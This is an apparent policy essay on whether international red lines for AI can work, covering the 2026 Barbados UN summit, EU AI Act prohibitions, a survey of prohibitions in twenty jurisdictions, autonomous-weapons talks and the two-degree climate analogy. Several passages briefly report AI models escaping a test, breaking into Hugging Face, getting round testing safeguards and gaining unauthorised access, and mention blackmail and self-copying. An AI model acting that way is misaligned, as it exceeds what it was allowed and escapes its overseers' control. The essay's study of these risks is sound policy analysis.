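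The UN co-hosted the last big meeting of the year, a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and excluded military uses of AI, so neither nuclear launch nor autonomous weapons was on the programme. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and languages.

At the summit, Guterres asked governments for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wanted in it: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice. None of these is a prohibition. Gill had told reporters beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He described it as something countries could use to build their own systems.

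Guterres did state one strict principle, that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Enforced literally, it would stop developers from training a stronger model until people knew how to control it. But he didn't explain who would measure that capacity, and every company at the summit could claim to agree with him. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, admitted that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but then argued that AI needed to spread more quickly, especially in poorer countries.

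Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the most specific demand. She wanted countries that buy AI to be able to cut off the supplier's models in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a laboratory should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. A buyer could test the cut-off before signing a contract, so it would be far easier to check than most of the red lines that scientists have proposed. But it would only protect Barbados from models it had bought, and would not stop an agent attacking the bank from a data centre in another country.

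The summit's closing document asked for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips and wanted support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. The Berliner Zeitung reported a target of about three billion dollars for a new fund, with no donors named. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's communications ministry thought the main message was that AI should be human-centred and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly. Finland had co-written the Call for Control, so its ministry would have had good reason to emphasise control if that had been the main message.

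### The deadline arrives

As of December 2026, the deadline that the Global Call for AI Red Lines proposed, governments have reached no international agreement on red lines for AI. The Barbados document is a political appeal from the hosts. The Call for Control and the Paris Call are voluntary, and neither sets a limit that developers may not cross. They also fall short of the campaign's more modest hope that some states would announce treaty talks. The promise about nuclear launch is the closest thing to a red line between major powers, and it predates the campaign by ten months.

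Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres has given governments another deadline. He wants his framework ready within a year, so around November 2027. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the US or China had pledged anything in response to his appeal.

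The talks on autonomous weapons suggest that a clear red line may not speed up negotiations. Guterres has long called for a ban, and repeated in Barbados that it is "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill, a position most people can understand at once. But shortly before the summit, governments meeting in Geneva only extended their negotiations until 2028. A simple demand can stay on an agenda for years without becoming an agreement, so a red line might keep catastrophic risk from being forgotten but do little to reduce it.

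### What brought catastrophic risk back

Governments returned to catastrophic risk in the year after the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was launched, but incidents and warnings from the AI companies explain the timing better than the campaign does. Governments ignored the subject at the Paris summit, eleven months after the Beijing list, and again in Delhi, five months into the campaign. In the consultation for the Geneva meeting, they still put capacity-building first.

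Later in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Fifteen American state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved. Within ten weeks, Türk had named escape from a test as a sign that AI is too powerful, and 22 leaders had endorsed the Call for Control. The leaders said they did so because capable systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They also mentioned warnings from scientists and technology executives.

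Guterres gave similar reasons in Barbados. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he cited recent cyberattacks and outages, along with leading developers' warnings about existential risk. The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Ministers may find a warning from people who sell AI harder to ignore than a list written by professors.

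Attention had also risen after warnings from the laboratories in 2023. In May of that year, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November, governments included the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration, although nobody had yet published a list of red lines for frontier AI.

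This explanation is incomplete, because some of the revival began before the Hugging Face break-in. France had invited the heads of several AI companies to the G7 summit in June, and participants in a later discussion told Tanner and colleagues that the UN panel's report, published at the start of July, had moved the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security. The number of leaders who raise AI at the UN is also a poor measure of concern about catastrophe. Gill counted 135 in September 2026, compared with three in 2017, but that count would include leaders who spoke only about jobs or access to chips.

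The lists may also have influenced what governments wrote once they were ready to act. The dangers that Macron's guests chose to evaluate were cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, which scientists and companies had been listing since 2024. Diplomats with a few weeks to draft a declaration tend to use material that already exists. Türk also borrowed the form, asking for "red lines" and not just for safer AI. But his examples, which included escaping from a test and blackmail, were closer to recent news than to the Beijing list, which mentions neither.

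Governments adopted the lists' subjects but not their prohibitions. They were willing to name the dangers, test for them and tell each other about accidents, but they did not say what would be too dangerous to allow. The incidents had made that question more urgent and more awkward to answer. In 2024, a ban on AI that can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own would have disrupted little, because no company was selling such a system. By September 2026 OpenAI was selling one, and the American government did not want to stop it.

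Catastrophic risk faded from the agenda after Bletchley. If incidents brought it back, it could fade again once they stop. Nothing governments signed in 2026 would require the next drafters to explain dropping it. The Global Dialogue's next session, in New York in May 2027, is the only one left in its current mandate.

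## Prohibitions written or negotiated as law

The European Union already has red lines for AI in law, with fines for crossing them. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited eight practices that legislators considered an unacceptable risk. None of them involves weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI.

### What the EU prohibits

According to Harneys' *The EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, nobody in the EU may develop, market or deploy AI systems that:

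- manipulate people's decisions by subliminal or deceptive means, in significantly harmful ways
- exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation in harmful ways
- score people on their behaviour or personality in ways that lead to unfair treatment
- build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
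- use biometric data to infer traits such as race, political views or sexual orientation
- identify people in public places in real time for the police, with limited exceptions

The eighth ban covers AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them.

These prohibitions apply to particular uses, so the same software can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. An employer may not use it to check whether call-centre staff sound cheerful, but a clinic could use it to help diagnose depression. Many of the bans also depend on conditions, such as whether manipulation caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and classed 90 per cent of the EU's prohibitions as conditional.

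The AI Act handles catastrophic risk through duties on developers rather than prohibitions. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. A voluntary code of practice lists the risks to assess, including loss of control over AI and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The employer with the emotion-reading software therefore breaks the law as soon as the software is used, whereas a developer whose model could help design a virus is required to manage that risk. Regulators might still force the developer to withdraw the model, but they would have to justify each withdrawal.

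This is partly because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, when most legislators knew AI as software that recognised faces or sorted job applications.

### Two additions in 2026

The EU added two prohibitions to the list in 2026, neither of which addresses catastrophic risk. Both took effect on 2 December. One covers AI that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, including material generated entirely by AI. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that the first ban followed international outrage over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had produced fake images of real people, including one of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini.

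Officials have described the new law differently. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members of the European Parliament behind it, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it". Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said the rules concern a system's purpose and use, not the technology, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

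Both are partly right. According to GSMinfo's *У ЄС заборонили інтимні дипфейки та зобов'язали маркувати ШІ-контент* (2026), a provider breaks the law if it makes a tool for generating intimate deepfakes, or if its tool can generate them because it lacks adequate safeguards. A company may still sell a general image generator if it takes steps such as filtering requests, checking the results and handling complaints. So even a ban on something almost everyone condemns contains a safeguard condition, much like the companies' promise at Seoul. But under the ban, regulators and courts, not the company, ultimately decide what is adequate, and they can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

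The ban has had a slow start. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national regulators the Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day how they were preventing the spread of nudification apps. The Commission was also still collecting comments on draft guidelines about what the bans mean.

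The additions to Article 5 did not displace any provisions on catastrophic risk, because it had none. But they suggest what kinds of harm get onto a legal list. The images had identifiable victims, some of them politicians, and hardly anyone would defend making them. The EU approved the revision in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the next revision will be a better test of whether incidents can also put loss of control on the list.

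### What twenty jurisdictions have forbidden

Legislators elsewhere have made similar choices. In June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. When a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a result. They used an AI model to find and code many of the provisions, then checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

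The team found 382 provisions, of which 85 (22 per cent) were in binding law. The EU and Brazil had more than half of these, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 concerned how people use AI, 24 concerned what a system can do, and 13 prohibited a harmful result, whatever its cause. About half of the use prohibitions were legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions.

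The worst dangers had the least coverage. One prohibition in the set concerned CBRN uplift, and none concerned offensive hacking. More prohibitions concerned loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those came from the United Arab Emirates, mostly in non-binding guidance. Only 54 per cent of all the prohibitions fit any of the Athens Roundtable domains that the team could compare, and 43 per cent fit the six domains named by the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The second figure is lower mainly because the campaign's six domains do not cover most surveillance laws, including eight provisions in Article 5.

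The governments that did address loss of control shared little wording. Emirati ethics guidance forbids AI to hurt or deceive people autonomously. The Australian state of New South Wales refers to limits on self-replication and to kill switches, while India's guidelines call for a person to approve critical actions. Under the EU's code of practice, developers promise not to proceed in certain circumstances. A diplomat basing a treaty on existing law would have four starting points and no shared threshold. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a level of capability at which it takes effect.

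These figures probably make the gap look wider than it is. The team left out defence and national security law, and most laws that do not mention AI. For example, a criminal ban on producing nerve gas also applies to someone who gets help from a chatbot, but it would not appear in the count. Such a law would still leave the developer free to release the chatbot. The study is a working paper and excludes the United States and China. One of the two people who designed it works for The Future Society, which co-launched the *Global Call*.

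### Are uses easier to prove?

Schwab and colleagues think prohibitions are most common where legislators can add them to existing law. Criminal law in most countries already forbids images of child abuse, defines who is liable and gives the police powers to investigate. Legislators need only amend it to cover AI-generated images. No similar body of law exists for software that copies itself, so a legislature would have to decide who is responsible, who inspects the software and what counts as a copy.

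These jurisdictions also have little power over the leading developers, because none of them hosts one. A ban in Peru on training a model with some dangerous capability would bind no one, though Peru could prohibit the model's use.

Another possible reason is that a breach is easier to prove. Someone who makes a fake intimate image leaves behind the image, a victim and perhaps a named account. To show that a model substantially helps people design weapons, a prosecutor would need access to the model, a study with volunteers and an expert willing to testify that the improvement was substantial, which an expert for the defence could dispute.

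The study gives this explanation only modest support. About half of the use prohibitions specify a way to detect breaches, compared with two fifths of the capability prohibitions, a much smaller difference than in legal force. Legislators also pass bans without asking how anyone would notice a violation. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 specify no means of detection, a higher share than among the conditional ones. Schwab and colleagues say this is because absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans tend to come with a regulator.

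Violations of some use prohibitions are also very hard to prove. Under the EU's ban on manipulation, a regulator has to show that a system used a deceptive technique, that the technique changed someone's decision, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to follow. If an AI shopping assistant nudges a lonely man into spending his savings, his relatives may be sure that it manipulated him, but the company can argue that he spent the money because he liked buying things.

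By contrast, some capabilities are easy to test. An inspector could download a nudification app, upload a colleague's photograph with her permission, and find out within a minute what the app can do, before anyone has been harmed. The same inspector could not test a model for help with smallpox that way, because a realistic test is dangerous and the results of a safe one are open to dispute. Legislators may care more about whether an official can check a red line easily and safely than about whether it concerns a use or a capability. Catastrophic capabilities mostly can't be checked that way, and a ban on them would also have no existing law to build on.

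### A ban on machines that choose whom to kill

The AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed those separately since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In an interview with Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the talks to a UN human rights investigator's warning that autonomous weapons might attack civilians.

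Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it uses its sensors to find a target and attacks without further human approval. The user may not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when. A remotely controlled drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot chooses the target and decides when to attack.

Supporters of a treaty want to ban only some of these weapons. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the coalition Stop Killer Robots has a similar plan, but instead of unpredictable weapons it would prohibit those that people cannot meaningfully control. Both plans would forbid a drone that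 hunts for people carrying rifles. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles would probably remain legal, with limits on where and how the navy could use it.

This is partly a use prohibition, because it would bar armies from letting a machine choose human targets, but it would also ban some weapons however they are used. The line is narrower and clearer than most proposed for civilian AI, though some cases are still unclear. For example, a drone that attacks tanks is aimed at a vehicle but will also kill the crew.

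The definition of autonomous weapons is also unsettled. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. In GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025), government experts provisionally agreed to describe them as systems able to "identify, select, and engage a target". If an officer identifies a group of soldiers and a drone selects which of them to attack, the drone fits the ICRC's definition but arguably not the draft's.

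Verification might be even harder. Two drones may differ only in a software setting that makes one wait for approval, and an inspector who examined the wreckage of one might not be able to tell whether it had that setting.

### Thirteen years of talks

The convention's 128 parties make decisions by consensus. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a text, and decided independently, all 128 would agree only about 28 per cent of the time. In practice governments influence each other, but the rule still lets one determined government block a decision.

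The experts' task has slowly become more ambitious. The first meetings, from 2014 to 2016, were informal discussions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 governments set up a group of experts, and they have had to renew its mandate several times since. At the 2021 review conference, many hoped for treaty negotiations, but Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a treaty, as Adevărul's *„Roboţii ucigaşi”, motiv de ceartă între ţările din ONU* reported. Governments instead asked the group to work on "possible measures" (UN, 2022). The following year they could not agree on how long it should meet. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2022) says Russia insisted on ten days for the next year's session, while many others wanted twenty.

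In 2023, governments told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (UN 2026). To get that consensus, they had to satisfy governments that opposed a treaty. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people should exercise judgement over such weapons. Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, complained that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

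### What the review conference decided

The next review conference ran from 16 November 2026 until after 4 a.m. on the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that governments begin negotiating rules. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The chair had to cancel some formal meetings because of Russia's procedural objections, and negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words.

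Governments agreed that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat on the losing side gave perhaps the fairest summary, telling Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

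The decision goes further than the one in 2021 because the experts now have to produce an instrument, not just ideas for one. But Russia or any other party can block that instrument in 2028, or accept it only as voluntary guidance.

### What the line gained and what it cost

The proposed ban has stayed on its agenda far longer than catastrophic risk stayed on the agenda of the AI summits. Governments mentioned catastrophic harm in their statement at Bletchley but not in the one from Paris fifteen months later. In Geneva, they have discussed the weapons the ban would cover for thirteen years, and most of them now want a treaty. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations. The committee can decide by majority, so no single state could block the resolution, but the resolution does not oblige anyone to negotiate.

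The clear line partly explains this, because supporters could repeat the same demand at every conference and count the states that agreed. The forum probably helped at least as much. Education ministers and chip companies are not invited to meetings of a convention on conventional weapons, and its expert group has only one subject. Each summit had a new host, who could choose new priorities. Catastrophic AI risk might have stayed on the agenda longer with an expert group of its own, even without a red line.

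The narrow, fixed subject kept other concerns from crowding out the ban, but it did not stop governments that would have to obey the rules from asking for looser ones. If van Rooijen is right about September, governments weakened the definition and the protections for civilians while the discussion was still about killer robots.

The loss of support from demanding a prohibition is easier to see here than in most attempts to set red lines, because the opponents gave their reasons. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States has also argued that autonomous weapons could have benefits such as greater precision. Both governments accepted the non-binding text in September, so a milder demand did keep them in the agreement. They seem to object at least as much to an international law on the subject as to this particular prohibition.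 The US government had shown the same reluctance to accept limits set by others when Anthropic put a limit on autonomous warfare in a contract.

A government may need such weapons and still support rules on them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. Developing countries have also been more open to these rules than they sometimes are to talk of AI safety. Dwan, who helped negotiate an earlier UN agreement on digital technology, recalls that some of them suspected safety rules were a way to deny them access to AI. A ban on autonomous weapons threatens few of their plans to use AI in schools or hospitals.

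The supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as some observers and former military officials have suggested. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, when the convention's consensus rule had produced only weaker limits. Most of the world's countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty could strictly prohibit autonomous weapons within a few years. It would bind Austria and New Zealand, and might make other armies more hesitant, but the countries making most of the weapons could keep making them.

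Delay may also mean that a treaty has to require more of governments. When the talks began, an autonomous drone attack was hypothetical. By 2021, a UN panel had reported that the first might already have happened in Libya, and activists now say that armies have used drones that can strike independently in a few conflicts, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. A treaty in 2013 would have required most governments only to forgo weapons they didn't yet have, while one in 2028 may have to require them to give up weapons they already own.

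## The two-degree climate limit and experiments on thresholds

No AI red line has existed long enough to show what a fixed limit does over decades. The nearest comparison is climate policy, where governments have argued for about thirty years over limiting global warming to two degrees Celsius above the pre-industrial average. The limit stayed in their agreements while the climate agenda grew, as supporters of AI red lines would hope, but emissions still rose.

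### How two degrees became the limit

At the Rio summit in 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but did not define "dangerous". *Limiting global warming to 2 °C* (Rahmstorf, 2014) traces the two-degree limit to a 1995 proposal by the German government's advisory council on global change. The EU's environment ministers backed the limit in 1996, and its heads of government did so in 2005. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below two degrees. A year later, in Cancún, the UN climate conference formally adopted the limit.

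The science was less exact than the Copenhagen wording suggests. Geden (2013), in *Modifying the 2°C Target*, points out that the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, had never explicitly argued for two degrees in its assessment reports. He thinks the number caught on partly because it is a whole number in a familiar unit, unlike parts per million of carbon dioxide. In The New York Times' *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), the political scientist David Victor gives most of the credit to campaigners, who wanted one simple number, won support for it in Europe, and then took it to the G8 and the UN. Victor also notes that the Cancún sentence begins "further recognizes", a phrase drafters use for background, and comes before governments agree to any action.

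The two-degree limit was short and fixed, so people could carry it unchanged from one forum to the next, as campaigners hope to do with AI red lines. Small island states and the least developed countries had long pushed for 1.5 degrees, and in Paris in 2015 governments made the limit stricter, agreeing to hold warming to "well below 2°C" while "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5.

The 1.5-degree goal is now close to failing. 2024 was the first calendar year in which the global average temperature was more than 1.5 degrees above the pre-industrial level. One hot year does not breach the Paris goal, which concerns the long-term average. But in October 2025 Guterres said that overshooting 1.5 degrees had become inevitable. Governments have kept the goal and now talk about bringing warming back down to 1.5 degrees later.

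### A yardstick on a crowded agenda

Climate talks soon covered much more than emissions. At Copenhagen, rich countries also promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. The Paris Agreement has separate articles on finance, adaptation, and loss and damage (harm that countries cannot avoid by adapting). In 2022, governments agreed to set up a fund for loss and damage.

Despite all this, the temperature limit stayed in the texts. A delegate who wanted money for sea walls had no reason to ask for its removal, and could even cite it in support. Geden suggested that developing countries would have a stronger case for help with adaptation if the world was going to pass two degrees.

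The limit also gave researchers something to measure pledges against. After Copenhagen, they calculated that emissions in 2020 should be no more than the equivalent of 44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world was already emitting about 50 billion when Geden wrote. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own pledge. Falkner (2016) describes the hope that "naming and shaming" would lead countries to raise their pledges once others could compare and review them. In *The Paris Agreement*, Höhne, Kuramochi and colleagues found that the first pledges added up to too little, a calculation nobody could make from a promise to keep AI safe.

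But a country could fall short without much embarrassment. By 2013, annual emissions had grown by more than a third since the Rio summit, and they were still growing in 2024. Geden (2016) blames the lack of any agreed way to divide the work among countries. Every government can claim that its policies fit the global target, and because only the world as a whole can miss it, each government can blame the others when that happens.

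This may also explain why almost every government accepted the limit. It named no country and required no particular cut from anyone, so governments gave up very little by supporting it.

### The case for dropping it, and the replies

In October 2014, Victor and Charles Kennel, a former director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, published a commentary in *Nature* called "Ditch the 2 °C warming goal". *Ditch the 2C warming goal* (Monroe, 2014) quotes their complaint that the target had "allowed politicians to pretend that they are organizing for action". They thought the world would almost certainly miss the target. Kennel added that diplomats who negotiate a temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to", because the goal does not specify what their countries must do.

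They also argued that pursuing the target had let governments ignore the need to adapt to climate change. This is the reverse of dilution, because a line on the gravest danger crowded out something else people needed.

Geden's main complaint was that the two-degree limit was falsely precise, because climate models give a wide range for the amount of greenhouse gas that would cause that much warming. For a two-in-three chance of staying below two degrees, the permissible concentration lay between 400 and 486 parts per million. For the same chance of staying below 2.5 degrees, it lay between 422 and 557. Governments that aimed for 450, the usual figure, might therefore meet the two-degree limit or only the 2.5-degree one.

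He also expected **reinterpretation**. As time ran out, modellers could make the target still look achievable by assuming faster cuts, accepting a 50 per cent chance of success instead of 67, or counting on future generations to remove more carbon dioxide from the air. Politicians could then redefine two degrees as a level to return to, perhaps after a fifty-year overshoot peaking at 2.3. Geden warned that a target of this kind can never fail. He compared it to the UN's 1970 target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, which nobody had abandoned although it was still unmet. *Define limits for temperature overshoot targets* later gave the same warning about 1.5 degrees, and governments' current statements about that goal largely confirm it.

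Rahmstorf replied that "unachievable" was a political judgement, which Victor and Kennel had presented as a fact. The IPCC's best estimate was that staying below two degrees would slow the growth of consumption by about 0.06 percentage points a year. He also gave a good reason for limiting temperature instead of greenhouse gases. Scientists' estimates of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide causes ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. If the science changed, governments would have to renegotiate a limit on concentration, but they could keep a limit on temperature and adjust their emissions. He feared that reopening the question a year before Paris would delay an agreement by years.

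Victor and Kennel wanted governments to track several "vital signs", such as ocean heat and Arctic temperatures. Rahmstorf thought a practical policy needed one indicator. Victor answered that central banks do not set interest rates from a single number.

Both sides had a point, because they wanted to use the number for different purposes. Temperature is directly tied to the harm, so it makes a durable goal, but no government controls it. A government can control its power stations, but a rule about power stations is only indirectly tied to the harm. The specification problem for AI red lines involves the same trade-off.

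### Ten players and a shared loss

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested another explanation for the limit's weak effect, which is that nobody knows where the danger begins. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game in groups of ten, without telling them that it was about climate.

Each student started with €31 and could spend up to €11 on poker chips for the group, buying up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. The cheap chips stood for ordinary cuts in emissions and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Before choosing, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither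 was binding.

Ten groups played each of four versions.

| Threshold | Loss for each player | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips | Between €10 and €20 | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips | €15 | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips | Between €10 and €20 | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

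Students who did not know how bad the loss would be cooperated as well as those who did, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was. In the twenty groups with an unknown threshold, a spinning wheel set it after the students had contributed. Only four of these groups had given enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the best chance any of them had was 20 per cent.

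### Why one player stops contributing

When the threshold is 150 chips, each player's fair share is 15. Suppose the nine other players contribute that much, for a total of 135 chips. If the tenth player does too, she pays €1 for ten cheap chips and €5 for five expensive ones. The group's 150 chips earn her €7.50, so she finishes with 31 − 6 + 7.50 = €32.50. If she contributes nothing, she saves €6, but the group misses the threshold and she loses €15. She finishes with 31 + 6.75 − 15 = €22.75, almost €10 less than if she had contributed her share.

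If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every number equally likely, the group is certain to be safe only if everybody contributes all 20 chips. The table shows what one player can then expect to end up with.

| Each of the nine others gives | She gives | Chance of the loss | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chips | 20 chips | 0% | €30.00 |
| 20 chips | 10 chips | 10% | €38.00 |
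| 10 chips | 10 chips | 100% | €20.00 |
| 10 chips | 0 chips | 100% | €20.50 |
| 0 chips | 0 chips | 100% | €16.00 |

If everyone else gives 20 chips, a player does better on average by keeping her expensive chips and accepting a 10 per cent risk of disaster. The others can work this out too. If they all keep their expensive chips, disaster is practically certain and giving the cheap ones is a waste, so nobody gives anything. Each player ends up with €16 when they could have had €30.

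The reason lies in what a single chip can do. With a known threshold, the last chip saves her €15. With a range of 100, one more expensive chip costs €1, pays her €0.05, and lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. More generally, if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of *R* chips, an expensive chip is worth buying only if

0.05 + 15/*R* ≥ 1,

so *R* can be no larger than about 15.8.

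Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by varying the range of possible thresholds. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, a range of 10, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. When it was between 140 and 160, a range of 20, all ten groups failed. The share of players who gave at least what they had pledged fell from 98 per cent with a known threshold to 80 per cent with a range of 10, 55 per cent with 20, and 18 per cent with 100.

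Groups still contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none, averaging 77 chips compared with 49 in Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*. By analogy, talk of "dangerous" climate change may have reduced emissions somewhat, though it did not stop them from growing. The three papers are not fully independent evidence, because their results for the known threshold and the widest range match and probably come from the same groups.

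### Does the result hold up?

A later experiment in Australia found a weaker version of the same pattern. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds, as reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of the money they had left.

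When the threshold was known to be $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only three of ten groups gave $120, its average value. Cooperation weakened but did not collapse, as the groups facing the uncertain threshold still contributed $101 on average, compared with $119 when the threshold was known.

Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups an early warning halfway through the game. A warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 barely helped, and four of ten groups reached $120. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, seven of ten did. With so few groups, the difference between those seven and the three that reached $120 without a warning could be chance. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, although that was only $22 per player.

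All these players were students or other members of a university community, and they had equal resources and small sums at stake. Governments differ in wealth and exposure, and they negotiate for decades, so the experiments are better evidence about the incentives than about how often real agreements will fail.

### What carries over to AI

The experiments lend less support to AI red lines than they seem to. The groups cooperated because they knew where the loss would begin. In Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, nature itself enforces an agreement when the threshold is known. Declaring a limit does not have that effect. In the 2012 game, students who did not know the threshold proposed a target of 166 chips on average but contributed only 77.

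Two degrees is a declared limit of this kind. Governments know that the climate does not suddenly turn dangerous at 2.0. The same is true of most AI red lines. Self-copying, for example, might be harmless in a thousand cases and catastrophic in the next, and nobody can say how capable a model must be before that happens. The students knew that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 and that every number was equally likely, whereas AI experts cannot agree on the range or the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies found groups do better when they know the odds, while others found no significant difference.

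Climate negotiators also have a common scale, which AI policymakers lack. According to Rahmstorf, the yearly global temperature usually strays only about 0.1 degrees from the long-term trend, so scientists can say fairly precisely how far away two degrees is. Most developers' thresholds depend on words like "meaningful". Even a precise result, such as a 10-point rise in the share of novices who complete a laboratory task, does not measure how much closer the world is to an engineered pandemic. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are early warnings that the danger is real, but they don't show how near it is, and in Australia a vague warning made little difference.

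AI red lines have one advantage over the two-degree limit, which is that a violation can be traced to a particular company. A model that copies itself has an identifiable developer, whereas emissions from every country mix in the same air, so a government can blame the world total. The disadvantage is that careful AI companies cannot undo a catastrophe caused by a careless one, while a few countries can make up for another's emissions by cutting their own faster.

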